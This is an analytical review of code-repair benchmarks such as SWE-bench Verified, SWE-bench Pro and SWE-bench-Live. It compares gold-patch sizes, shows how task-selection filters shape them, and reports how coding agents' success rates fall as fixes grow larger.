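Most of the means below come from the recount by Deng and colleagues. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides medians for four collections, including its own set of tasks about making software faster. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which has 1,319 Python tasks from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. The figures for DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks, come from *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026).

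| Benchmark | Tasks measured | Mean files | Median files | Median hunks | Mean lines | Median lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Java bugs* | | | | | | |
| Defects4J | 395 | | 1 | | | 4 (edited lines counted once) |
| Bears | 251 | | | | | 8 |
| GitBug-Java | 199 | | 1 | 2 | 24.6 | 11 |
| *Resolved issues* | | | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.25 | | | 14.3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1.66 | | | 37.7 | about 15 |
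| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 1.74 | | | 47.8 | 9.5 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 2.48 | | | 69.8 | |
| SWE-bench-Live | 1,319 | 3.3 | 2 | 3 | 102.6 | 24 |
| Multi-SWE-bench, "mini" subset | | | | | 135.4 | 24 |
| *Bug fixes mixed with other work* | | | | | | |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 5.07 | | | 169.5 | |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 21.15 | | | 610.3 | |
| DeepSWE | 25 | 7.24 | | | 730.2 | |
| SWE-Journey | 30 | 10.23 | | | 768.3 | |
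| *Optimisation* | | | | | | |
| GSO | 102 | | | | 231.5 | 108 |

Blank cells are figures that these studies do not give. SWE-bench-Live also has a mean of 9.0 hunks per patch, three times its median.

### What the uniform recount adds

The mean gold patch in SWE-bench Pro is 12 times as long as in Verified. Pro's patches edit about four times as many files and change about three times as many lines in each file (33 compared with 11). Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), who built mathematical proofs of correctness for benchmark tasks in *SWE-PROOF*, also counted functions. Patches modify or add nine functions on average in Pro, compared with two in Verified.

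The recount also separates added lines from removed ones. The average Verified patch adds 9.9 lines and removes 4.4, and the average Pro patch adds 120.3 and removes 49.2. Counting an edited line once, instead of as one removal and one addition, would lower these totals by at most the number of removed lines. Verified's mean would then be between 9.9 and 14.3 lines and Pro's between 120.3 and 169.5, so the counting rule cannot explain the gap between the two benchmarks.

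Even a uniform count includes whatever the benchmark's builders put into the gold patches. The SWE-bench team compared the code at the point where a pull request's branch began with the code just after the merge. If other developers merged changes in the meantime, some of those changes could end up in the patch. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) cites a SymPy task that is missing from Verified for this reason. The paper doesn't estimate how common the problem is, so its effect on SWE-bench's mean is unknown. The problem can only help explain why some patches look too large.

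SWE-rebench itself has 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 projects. To avoid this problem, Badertdinov and colleagues take the last commit on the pull request's own branch where it still exists. But they also keep only changes that affect 1 to 15 files, and their smaller benchmark of 294 tasks has patches of at most 3 files and 500 words. An average patch size for either set would reflect those limits as much as the bugs.

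### Means and medians in the benchmarks

Shetty and colleagues got a mean of 12.6 lines for Verified, slightly below the recount's 14.3. Both teams count lines by the same rule, but Shetty and colleagues identify test files by patterns in file names and paths. Their smallest Verified patch has zero lines, and since a gold patch has to change something, their patterns probably removed some code that was not a test. A few such mistakes would hardly change the median.

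Shetty and colleagues use a label for one of the other sets that could refer to more than one benchmark. It is fairly safe to assume they mean SWE-bench Multilingual, because they describe the set as multilingual and report a mean of 46.6 lines, close to the recount's 47.8.

The mean patch size is a little over twice the median in Verified, about four times in SWE-bench-Live, five times in SWE-bench Multilingual and nearly six times in the Multi-SWE-bench subset. The ratio depends largely on the longest patches. Verified's longest patch has 215 lines, compared with 5,888 in the full SWE-bench, and adds less than half a line to Verified's mean. The longest patch in SWE-bench Multilingual has 3,178 lines and adds more than 10 lines to the mean.

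The order of the benchmarks depends on whether they are ranked by mean or median patch size. SWE-bench Multilingual has a lower median than the full SWE-bench, but a few large tasks raise its mean above that of the full set. Across the sets of resolved issues, the medians range from 6 to 24 lines and the means from 14 to 135.

SWE-bench-Live's median patch is longer than SWE-bench's, although both contain Python tasks selected in much the same way. This may be partly because most of SWE-bench-Live's tasks come from different projects. Only 216 of its 1,319 tasks come from projects that SWE-bench also uses, and fix sizes vary a great deal between projects, as Beale's medians for TensorFlow and Django show.

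### How the benchmarks compare with real fixes

Verified's median and mean patch sizes are almost the same as those of Beale's tagged kernel fixes, which are measured per commit. Kernel patch series are a better match for pull requests, and Verified's median is half of theirs and its mean less than a third. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the series figures are upper estimates.

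The typical patch in the full SWE-bench is large enough to match the kernel series, but very large patches are rarer. SWE-bench-Live has a higher median and mean patch size than the kernel series. The claim that benchmark patches are smaller than open-source fixes is therefore reasonable for Verified, partly right for SWE-bench and wrong for SWE-bench-Live, at least when the kernel is the standard.

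Company code is a harder standard for the benchmarks to meet. SWE-bench-Live comes closest to Meta's sample, where the median change has 39 lines. Google's sample of 2,000 fixes has a median of about 100 lines. No resolved-issue benchmark with a published median comes near that, even if leaving out tests would halve Google's figure to about 50.

### Why the figures for SWE-bench Pro disagree

Readers can find at least four averages for the size of a SWE-bench Pro patch.

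| Who measured it | Tasks | Mean lines | Mean files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's developers | The benchmark as released | 107.4 | 4.1 |
| Ma and colleagues | Probably the Python tasks | 146 | |
| Deng and colleagues | All 731 public tasks | 169.5 | 5.07 |
| Tan and colleagues | Apparently 25 selected tasks | 361.0 | 5.44 |

The developers, at Scale AI, published their figure in the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark. Their average may include their private tasks, which an outside recount cannot include. That would explain a gap only if the private tasks are smaller than the public ones. The developers may also have counted lines differently.

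Ma and colleagues applied their method only to the Python tasks in Pro, so their average probably covers those tasks alone. Deng and colleagues classified 38.3% of Pro's tasks as involving Go and 25.9% as involving JavaScript or TypeScript, which leaves a little over a third for Python. If the Python tasks average 146 lines, the others must average about 180 for the overall mean to be 169.5. That difference is believable, since the 2018 comparison of GitHub projects also found shorter fixes in languages such as Python than in languages such as Go.

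The mean of 361.0 changed lines is the least representative. It comes from Tan and colleagues' study of how agents cope when a user edits the code during a task. The study used 25 Pro tasks that an earlier benchmark, SWE-Interact, had selected for long sessions with a simulated user. That selection may have favoured large tasks, but the high mean could also be due to chance. The 25 tasks have only about 4,800 more changed lines in total than 25 average Pro tasks, and one enormous patch could account for the whole difference. The number of files supports this explanation, since it is only slightly higher than in the recount.

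Tan and colleagues' counting method is unlikely to be the cause. They report 13.3 lines and 1.20 files for Verified, close to the recount's 14.3 and 1.25. If they had counted tests, the Verified figure should have been noticeably higher.

Four teams' averages for Verified agree to within two lines, while the averages for Pro differ by a factor of more than three. Verified has no patch above 215 lines, so almost any large sample of it gives a similar mean. Pro has larger patches, so its mean depends much more on which tasks the researchers include. Pro's mean of 169.5 lines is the best one to compare with other benchmarks, because it covers every public task and uses the same rule for all of them.

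None of these teams gives a median for Pro. In the sets of resolved issues, the mean is two to six times the median. If the same holds for Pro, its median is about 30 to 80 lines. Its typical patch would then be larger than in the other issue-based sets but smaller than in Google's sample, unless tests account for much of Google's figure. The estimate is rough because Pro's developers chose its tasks partly for their size.

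### Features, optimisation and whole releases

Larger gold patches make a benchmark a better match for real bug fixes only if those patches fix bugs. Deng and colleagues had a language model label the kinds of work involved in each task in several benchmarks, and a task could have more than one label.

| Kind of work | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-EVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 90.0% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
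| Adding features | 6.4% | 27.2% | 25.0% |
| Restructuring code | 2.0% | 13.7% | 20.8% |
| Changing configuration | 1.8% | 12.3% | 4.2% |

Nearly half of Pro's tasks lack the bug-fixing label, so its mean of 169.5 lines also reflects other kinds of work. The recount gives no separate mean for the bug fixes. If patches for the tasks without the label were three times as long as those for the tasks with it, the bug fixes would average about 87 lines, still six times Verified's mean. The mix of tasks could account for the whole gap only if the other patches were far more than three times as long as the bug fixes. The labels are only approximate, and a task with the bug-fixing label may also add a feature.

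SWE-EVO's 48 tasks are further from single bug fixes because they are based on how software changes between versions. An average task changes 610 lines in 21 files. A release usually contains many separate changes, so a task's size depends mainly on how much work went into the release. The average patch adds 358 lines and removes 252, a higher ratio of removed to added lines than in Verified or Pro, which is consistent with SWE-EVO's larger share of restructuring.

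GSO, a benchmark by Shetty and colleagues, consists of optimisation tasks rather than bug fixes in the usual sense. The researchers searched the histories of 10 code bases for commits that made the software faster, and an agent has to match the speed that the developers achieved. About 60% of the tasks require changes to code in languages other than Python. Making software faster often means replacing an algorithm or reorganising the data it uses, so the patches are long for reasons unrelated to repair. The researchers also considered the number of lines and files when they chose the tasks, so the median of 108 lines partly reflects their selection.

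The main text of the GSO paper describes the developers' commits as "averaging 108 lines", but the appendix gives 108 as the median and 231.5 as the mean. Comparing 108 with Pro's mean would wrongly suggest that GSO's patches are smaller, when their mean is over a third larger.

DeepSWE's average of 730.2 lines across 7.24 files apparently comes from only the 25 tasks that SWE-Interact selected. The same selection process gave a mean for Pro that was twice the mean for all its public tasks, so DeepSWE's figure could also be far from the full benchmark's average. The figure shows that some DeepSWE tasks are very large, but it isn't enough to rank DeepSWE against SWE-EVO or any other benchmark.

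Deng and colleagues deliberately built long tasks for SWE-Journey by having language models plan a series of related changes to an existing project and write the reference patches, so these patches are not records of what developers did. Each task combines about 20 subtasks, and the 768.3 lines are the total for all of them. That is about 39 lines per subtask, almost the same as the mean patch in the full SWE-bench. SWE-Journey's patches are therefore longer because each task includes more changes.

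## How task selection changes patch size

Benchmark builders start from a project's history and discard most of it. Some of their selection criteria affect patch size indirectly. SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Pro also limit it directly.

### From pull request to task

SWE-bench's 12 projects come from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects because such projects tend to have good documentation and tests. The table below shows how many of the projects' pull requests remained after each stage, and what share came from Django. Django's patches average 18.5 changed lines, the fewest of any project in the benchmark.

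| Stage | Left | Share from Django |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | 93,139 | 18% |
| Merged, with a linked issue and changed tests | 11,407 | 25% |
| Passed the test run | 2,294 | 37% |
| Chosen for Verified after human review | 500 | Nearly half |

The last share comes from Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

Each pull request had to be linked to an issue, which a program checked by searching its title, description and commit messages for phrases such as "fixes #24". This condition excludes repairs of bugs that nobody reported. Developers who correct a small mistake as soon as they notice it often have no issue to cite, so the condition probably removes many tiny fixes. It also removes large clean-ups that nobody requested. The condition may raise the typical size of a bug fix, as the 2017 kernel study suggested.

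Brand and Denain argue that requiring a merged pull request with changed tests strongly favours small, isolated bugs, but the evidence is mixed. Single-file fixes are more common in BugsPHP's test set, which requires a failing test, than in its training set. However, Google's null pointer fixes suggest that requiring tests also excludes many tiny repairs. SWE-bench-Live applies much the same conditions as SWE-bench and still has a larger median patch, so requiring tests does not necessarily make patches as small as those in SWE-bench Verified.

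The test run eliminated four-fifths of the remaining candidates. About half usually dropped out because the old version of the project would not install or the tests would not run. Others had no test that went from failing to passing. Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch creates, since a model could not guess its name. That rule mostly affects patches that add new code, which are likely to be longer than average.

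The test run also changed the mix of projects. About 30% of Django's candidates remained, but only 14% of those from xarray, a data-analysis library whose patches average 125 lines. With the candidates' mix of projects and the same average for each project, the mean patch would be about 13% longer.

Automating installation does not remove this bias. Badertdinov and colleagues used a language model to write installation instructions for thousands of projects, but the instructions worked for at least one task in only 31% of them. Projects that are easy to install may not have fixes of typical size.

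OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In all, the review removed 68.3% of the tasks.

The reviewers also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer. About 22% of the original tasks would take more than an hour, compared with only 9% of Verified's. OpenAI had tried to prevent this shift by keeping as many of the longer tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random. Its percentages imply that only about one in eight of the longer tasks passed the review, compared with more than a third of the quicker ones.

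Longer tasks have larger patches. Brand and Denain report that fixes in Verified average 5 changed lines when estimated to take under 15 minutes, 14 lines for 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines for one to four hours. If Verified had the original share of longer tasks, and patch sizes stayed the same within each group, its mean would rise from 14 lines to about 20. The mean for the full SWE-bench is 37.7 lines, so most of the gap has another cause. Much of the gap exists because Verified has almost no very large patches.

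OpenAI expected its strict rule to remove some sound tasks along with the flawed ones, so the missing longer tasks were not all flawed. A more lenient review might have left a set with larger patches. The rule also let some flawed tasks through, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

### Explicit size rules

SWE-bench Lite limits patch size. According to the SWE-bench website, it excludes every task whose gold patch edits more than one file, has more than three hunks, or creates or deletes a file. It also excludes tasks whose issue descriptions are very short or contain images or outside links, and tasks whose tests check error messages. Its 300 tasks are a sample of those that remain.

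Lite's one-file limit alone excludes a quarter of SWE-bench, which is hard to reconcile with the website's description of Lite as preserving the full benchmark's difficulty range. OpenAI describes Lite as a deliberately easier subset. Lite's exclusion of larger patches also matters for the Google comparison, because Google's machine-reported bugs resembled Lite in patch size.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) excludes edits of 1 to 10 lines and keeps only changes that span multiple files. Its developers set these limits because, they say, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines, while company work often needs hundreds of lines across several files. More than 100 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks change over 100 lines.

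The 161 tasks that change only one or two lines make up 32% of Verified. That share is not unusual, since 28% of the tagged fixes in Beale's kernel data also change one or two lines. Pro's minimum patch size would exclude more than half of the kernel fixes and two-thirds of the PHP fixes in BugsPHP. Its multi-file rule alone would leave at most 71 of Verified's tasks. Pro can test whether an agent can handle larger changes, but its average patch size is a poor guide to the size of a typical fix.

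Pro's developers also relaxed some of the conditions that remove large patches from SWE-bench. They worked from pairs of consecutive commits and had people rewrite incomplete descriptions instead of discarding the tasks. Each task lists its requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect, so a patch that adds a new function can stay in the benchmark. The developers also capped each project at about 100 tasks, so no project can dominate as Django does in Verified.

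### Single-file tasks in SWE-bench's three sets

Jimenez and colleagues also released a training split of about 19,000 pull requests with linked issues. *SWE-Bench Verified ⊊ real-world SWE tasks* (Ganhotra, 2024) compares the number of files changed by the gold patches in this split, in the test set of 2,294 benchmark tasks, and in Verified.

| Files in the gold patch | Training split | Test set | Verified |
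|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 75.1% | 85.8% |
| 2–5 | 40.0% | 21.7% | 13.8% |
| 6 or more | 10.3% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks counted | 17,660 | 2,294 | 500 |

Verified has far fewer multi-file tasks than the training split, so Ganhotra reasons that it does not represent real work if the training split does. The leading systems of the time also did worse on multi-file tasks, so the difference would raise their scores.

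The counts are sound, but the training split may not represent real work well. It comes from 37 Python projects outside the test set, and the average number of files per patch varies between projects even within the test set, from 1.4 in pytest to 2.45 in xarray. Some of the difference between 49.7% and 75.1% may therefore come from the choice of projects rather than from filtering. The change from the test set to Verified is easier to interpret because Verified is a subset of the test set.

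The training split also skips two of the filters. Jimenez and colleagues did not require changed tests for it, so they could not check its patches by running tests. The split can include changes to documentation or settings that no test could grade. It also isn't limited to bug fixes, and new features tend to need changes to more files.

Gold patches include documentation, so a one-file repair would become a two-file patch in a project that asks for a changelog entry with every fix. Ganhotra's claim that the files in a gold patch "must be modified" is therefore too strong.

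The table covers 17,660 of the 19,008 entries because Ganhotra's software could not read the other 1,348. The single-file share of the training split would be 53.3% if all the missing patches edited one file and 46.2% if none did. Both figures are far below the test set's share.

Studies of bug fixes outside SWE-bench give mixed results. In SWE-bench's training split, 82% of patches edit at most three files, in line with Zhong and Su's figure for Java bugs. The share is 93% in the test set and 98% in SWE-bench Verified. But Zhong and Su's figure is not directly comparable, because Java fixes tend to touch more files than Python fixes and their study combined all the commits for a bug.

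PHP fixes are closer to the test set than to the training split. In BugsPHP, which excludes fixes of more than three files, 76% of fixes edit one file. With the same limit, the share would be 61% in the training split and 81% in the test set. Most kernel fixes also edit one file. The share of open-source bug fixes that edit one file probably lies between those of the training split and Verified, and it varies by project.

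### Confirmed bugs in 100 projects

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 open-source projects in 22 languages. An agent receives an old version of a project and has to find its bugs without bug reports, so the benchmark required a version of each project that contained many known bugs at the same time.

The researchers began with pull requests linked to issues, or commits linked to bug reports where a project did not use pull requests. For each fix, they traced the edited lines back through the project's history to estimate when the bug first appeared. They then chose a version that contained as many reproducible bugs as possible.

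| Stage | Bugs left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 704,386 |
| Fixes a bug, changes tests, and passes other basic filters | 146,520 |
| Patches apply to the chosen version | 19,470 |
| Tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 9,057 |
| Quality control | 4,068 |

The median fix in SWE-sweep changes 7 lines in one file, and the mean is 16.3 lines. In SWE-bench Verified, the median is 6 lines and the mean is 14.3. Small patches are therefore not limited to Python or to Verified's 12 well-known projects. SWE-sweep leaves documentation out of its patches, which makes them slightly smaller than they would be under SWE-bench's rule.

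Its filters may still favour small fixes. The explicit size limit is loose, since a fix and its tests together may touch up to 99 files and change almost 10,000 lines. This limit can lower the mean by removing a few very large patches, but it hardly affects the median. The longest remaining fix has 3,905 lines and adds about one line to the mean.

The requirement that a patch apply to an old version probably matters more. It removed 87% of the candidates that had passed the basic filters. A patch that edits many places is more likely to touch code that was different in the old version. Lieret and colleagues recovered some of these bugs by having an agent adapt the patches, and 1,806 of the final bugs depend on an adapted patch. But the agent reported failure in 39% of its attempts, probably more often on large patches.

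The choice of version also favours bugs that stayed in the code for a long time. The lines that needed repair had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days before the chosen version, and the developers' fix came another 293 days later. This may not affect patch size much, because Beale found the same median fix size for old and new kernel bugs.

Three language models judged whether an agent could recognise each candidate bug from the project's own code and documentation. All three had to agree, and this check rejected 40% of the candidates. Most of the rejected changes added a feature instead of correcting a fault, so excluding them gives a better picture of bug fixes. However, the check could also remove large repairs where the correct behaviour was an undocumented design decision.

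Another check required each bug to have a single root cause, which removed about 10% of the candidates. Excluding pull requests that fix two unrelated things makes patches smaller, but also makes their size a more accurate measure of one repair. A bug with one cause could still need edits in several places.

Beale's kernel fixes didn't have to pass a test run or come with a bug report, yet their median and mean sizes are almost the same as SWE-sweep's, so benchmark filters are probably not the main reason the typical fix is small. SWE-sweep is weaker evidence about large fixes, which its filters are more likely to have removed. Neither dataset covers private code.

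The tests in SWE-sweep average 37 changed lines, more than twice as many as the fixes, so counting both would more than triple the mean. If tests make up the same proportion of changed lines in Google's sample of 2,000, removing them would lower its median from about 100 lines to about 30. That is below the 50 lines suggested by Herbold and colleagues' data and close to SWE-bench-Live's median of 24. The estimate is rough because it applies a ratio of means to a median.

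### Bug fixes and feature requests

Selection also changes the kind of work in a benchmark. Some of the issues behind SWE-bench have labels that name a type. About a quarter of those labels mark new features, and the rest mark bugs or regressions (faults in something that used to work). In Verified, about 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, according to an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite. The recount found a similar share.

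In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured how much patch size depends on task type. They had a language model sort the tasks in Verified and Pro into bug fixes and feature requests, and its labels matched human judgement 95% of the time. They then selected 381 tasks with detailed descriptions for an experiment on how users word their requests.

| RealSWE tasks | Number | Mean files | Median files | Mean lines | Median lines |
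|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 192 | 3 | 2 | 82 | 36 |
| Feature requests | 189 | 5 | 4 | 187 | 118 |

The mean feature request is 2.3 times as long as the mean bug fix, and the median is more than three times as long. A benchmark that includes more feature requests will therefore have larger patches even if its bug fixes are no bigger.

Both sizes are high for their source benchmarks. The selected tasks average 134 lines, compared with 94 for the tasks that Kim and colleagues left out. The two groups together average about 106 lines, which matches the recount's figures for Verified and Pro combined. The difference therefore comes from task selection, not from a different way of counting lines.

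The 2.3 ratio probably overstates the effect of task type, because it mixes two benchmarks. Verified supplied about half of the bug fixes that Kim and colleagues could choose from but fewer than a fifth of the feature requests. Most of the feature requests therefore came from Pro, which has larger patches by design.

Even at face value, the ratio is smaller than the threefold difference assumed earlier, and under that assumption Pro's bug fixes were still six times as long as Verified's average patch. Pro's size rules and choice of projects must therefore account for much of the gap between the two benchmarks.

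## Success rates of coding agents by patch size

Coding agents solve tasks that need small fixes more often than tasks that need large ones. Researchers have found this on several benchmarks, with different models and measures of size. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to size, because tasks with large patches often differ in other ways too. The most detailed breakdowns date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

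### SWE-bench-Live in 2025

Zhang and colleagues broke down results on SWE-bench-Live by the number of files and lines in the patch. They ran OpenHands, an open-source program for running coding agents, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The agent could take at most 60 steps per task.

| Gold patch | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One file and fewer than 5 lines | 48% |
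| Three or more files, or more than 100 lines | Under 10% |
| Seven or more files | None |
| All 1,319 tasks | 19.25% |

The agent changed the same files as the gold patch in only 48% of tasks. Even if all its successes were among those tasks, it would have solved only 40% of them.

With the same settings, the agent solved 43.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, more than twice its score on SWE-bench-Live. Live's patches are larger, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not all of it. The median Verified patch has 6 lines, so fewer than half of the tasks have patches under five lines. If the agent solved those at the 48% rate it reached on Live tasks of that size, it must have solved at least 38% of the others to score 43.2% overall. On Live, it solved fewer than 20% of the tasks with patches of five lines or more, though those patches are also larger than the corresponding ones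 in Verified.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models and agents had become too well adapted to SWE-bench's 12 projects. Within Live, the agent solved 23.0% of the 216 tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of the rest, even though the shared projects have more code. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the age of the tasks may matter more. Brand and Denain report that half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, so the training data of a model released in 2025 could easily include the fixes.

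The program that runs the model also affects every figure in the table. Brand and Denain cite scores of 62.3% and 70.2% on Verified for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in two other setups. A better program or a higher step limit would probably have raised the success rates on Live too, perhaps most for the larger fixes.

### How much file count explains

In December 2024, the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified solved 55% to 61% of the single-file tasks but only 8% to 25% of the multi-file tasks. These figures come from Ganhotra's *SWE-Bench Verified ⊊ real-world SWE tasks*, which also gives results for the full SWE-bench of 2,294 tasks. One system, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), appears in both sets of results in the same version.

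| Gold patch | Solved in Verified | Solved in the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 57.6% (247 of 429) | 34.9% (602 of 1,723) |
| More than one file | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 12.6% (72 of 571) |
| All tasks | 53.0% | 29.4% |

The full benchmark has more multi-file tasks than Verified (24.9% compared with 14.2%), which lowers its score. To estimate by how much, we can keep the agent's success rates on Verified and apply the full benchmark's mix of tasks:

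(0.751 × 57.6%) + (0.249 × 25.4%) = 49.6%

The different mix therefore lowers the score by 3.4 points, from 53.0% to 49.6%. The actual gap is 23.6 points, so file count explains about a seventh of it. Similarly, if the full benchmark had Verified's mix of tasks, the agent's score there would rise by 2.4 points, from 29.4% to 31.8%.

The other 20 points come from differences between tasks with the same file count. Verified's tasks are also part of the full benchmark, so we can estimate how the agent did on the tasks outside Verified. If it solved the same Verified tasks in both runs, it solved 27% of the single-file tasks outside Verified, less than half its rate on those in Verified.

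Some of this difference could still be due to size, because single-file patches vary in length and Verified has almost none of the very long patches in the full benchmark. But many of the other tasks also had unclear descriptions or overly strict tests, so an agent could fail them even if the fix was a single line. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests could even fail because of the operating system or the version of Python.

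### Estimated time

In Brand and Denain's figures for Verified, the time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers rise with the length of the gold patch.

| Estimated time | Share of Verified | Average changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | |

The averages are consistent with time rising in proportion to length. At two and a half minutes per line, fixes of average length would take about 13, 35 and 125 minutes, each within the estimated range. But these are group averages, and individual fixes may vary widely. The reviewers may also have based their estimates partly on the length of the developers' fix, which would make the match less informative.

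Actual times can differ a lot from the estimates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked engineers to fix six of the tasks. Reviewers had estimated that four of these would take under 15 minutes each, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to correct the estimates, and Brand and Denain note that METR did not specify how well the engineers knew the code.

### A combined measure of size

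Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, combined files, hunks and lines into one score:

complexity = files + hunks + (changed lines ÷ 10)

The invented fix from the first section, which changes 7 lines in 3 hunks across 2 files, scores 5.7. A single 100-line edit in one file scores 12, while replacing one line in each of ten files scores 22. The formula's weights therefore reflect a judgement that scattered changes are harder than long ones.

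OmniCode has 494 tasks in which an agent must resolve an issue, some taken from SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench. Sonwane and colleagues tested five models with SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best in Java and C++.

| Language | Average complexity, all tasks | Solved by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average complexity, solved | Average complexity, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
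| Python | 7.1 | 56.4% | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Java | 19.2 | 31.2% | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| C++ | 47.6 | 19.6% | 9.2 | 54.3 |

In all three languages, the tasks each of the five models failed were more complex on average than the ones it solved. The size of the gap is less certain, because a few very large patches can raise an average by a lot. The tasks in the three languages also come from different projects, so the lower success rates in Java and C++ may be partly due to the languages or the projects' code.

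Sonwane and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $2, which also limited the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68.9% of the Python tasks, the most of any model, but only 15.6% of the Java tasks and 8.0% of the C++ tasks. It often reached the limit before producing a patch, and those attempts counted as failures. Larger fixes take more reading and more steps, so a fixed budget makes agents look worse on them.

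### The size of the agent's own patch

Researchers at Fujitsu broke down results on Verified by size in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026). Their agent used Qwen3.5-27B, a small model with downloadable weights, and attempted each task eight times. It then ran the tests written in each attempt against the patches from all the others to choose one patch, and solved 74.8% of the tasks.

Patch size here refers to the agent's patch rather than the gold patch. The agent succeeded in 81.7% of the tasks where its patch had one to four lines, compared with 41.7% where it had more than 100. But size was only a weak guide to success on individual tasks. The correlation between patch length and success was −0.197, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation in success.

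An agent may also write a long patch because it has misunderstood a bug that one line would fix. Failed patches added a median of 8 lines, compared with 3 for patches that passed.

When the Fujitsu researchers then adjusted for how often other systems had solved each task, patch length no longer had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that hard tasks lead to both longer patches and more failures. But the adjustment can't rule out an effect of size. If larger fixes are harder for every agent, the other systems' success rates already include that effect, so adjusting for them removes it.

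### Gold patches and the smallest possible fix

An agent may be able to fix a bug with a smaller change than the developers made. Ganhotra's *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* examined which files the ten leading systems of December 2024 edited in Verified's 71 multi-file tasks. Between them, the systems solved 29 of these tasks, and for 20 of the 29, at least one passing patch edited only one file.

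In one Django task, the gold patch edits five files, but none of the seven systems that passed the tests edited more than two of them. In one scikit-learn task, the second file in the gold patch is an example script, so changing it was probably not necessary to fix the bug. In two other tasks, the systems that passed edited none of the files in the gold patch.

Even the low success rates on multi-file tasks in 2024 overstate how well agents coordinated changes across files, because most of the multi-file tasks they solved could be solved by changing one file. Patches that pass the tests may still be incomplete, and Ganhotra expects that many of these would need significant changes before a project could merge them.

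Gold patches can also cover more than the issue describes. OpenAI gives the example of a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that fixed three problems in one function. The task in Verified describes only one of them, so the gold patch is larger than a fix for the described problem needs to be. The tests check all three, and models often failed the task after fixing the one described.

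### Unneeded edits by agents and developers

For tasks that agents solve, the length of the gold patch is a reasonable guide to how much non-test code an agent writes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) studied 6,728 passing patches for Verified tasks from 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. Excluding test files, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. The ratio was 2.33 when the agents' tests were included, but the developers' patches exclude tests.

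Goel and colleagues also measured how much of each patch was necessary. They split each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, they counted 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch as unneeded, compared with 14% in a developer's patch.

Larger gold patches have more of this unneeded code. Across all the gold patches, a third of the blocks (434 of 1,317) were unneeded, but the average share per patch was only 14%. The average is lower because many patches have only one block, and undoing it always brings back the bug. The unneeded blocks must therefore be concentrated in patches with many blocks.

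A block that isn't needed to pass the tests may still do something useful, because the tests may not check what it does. Goel and colleagues had a language model write additional checks for these blocks. In the developers' patches, undoing the block changed the program's behaviour in 84% of the cases they checked. Developers often fix more than the tests require, so an agent can pass them with a smaller fix.

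Whether agents or developers write more unneeded code depends on the definition. When Goel and colleagues also counted code as needed if it made the program behave like the developers' version, the unneeded share fell to 3% for developers and 7.5% for agents. This definition favours developers, because anything their patch does counts as intended. When the researchers counted any code that changed the program's behaviour as needed, the shares were almost equal, at 3.0% for developers and 2.2% for agents.

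### Scores in 2026

Newer models score far higher than those of 2024 and 2025. R&D World (2026) collected these scores in June from material the models' developers published.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | | 58.6% |

Several newer models have come out since. In Goel and colleagues' November study, the 18 models, using Copilot CLI, solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of Verified. Some of these models are small and cheap, and the setup differs from the one used for the June scores.

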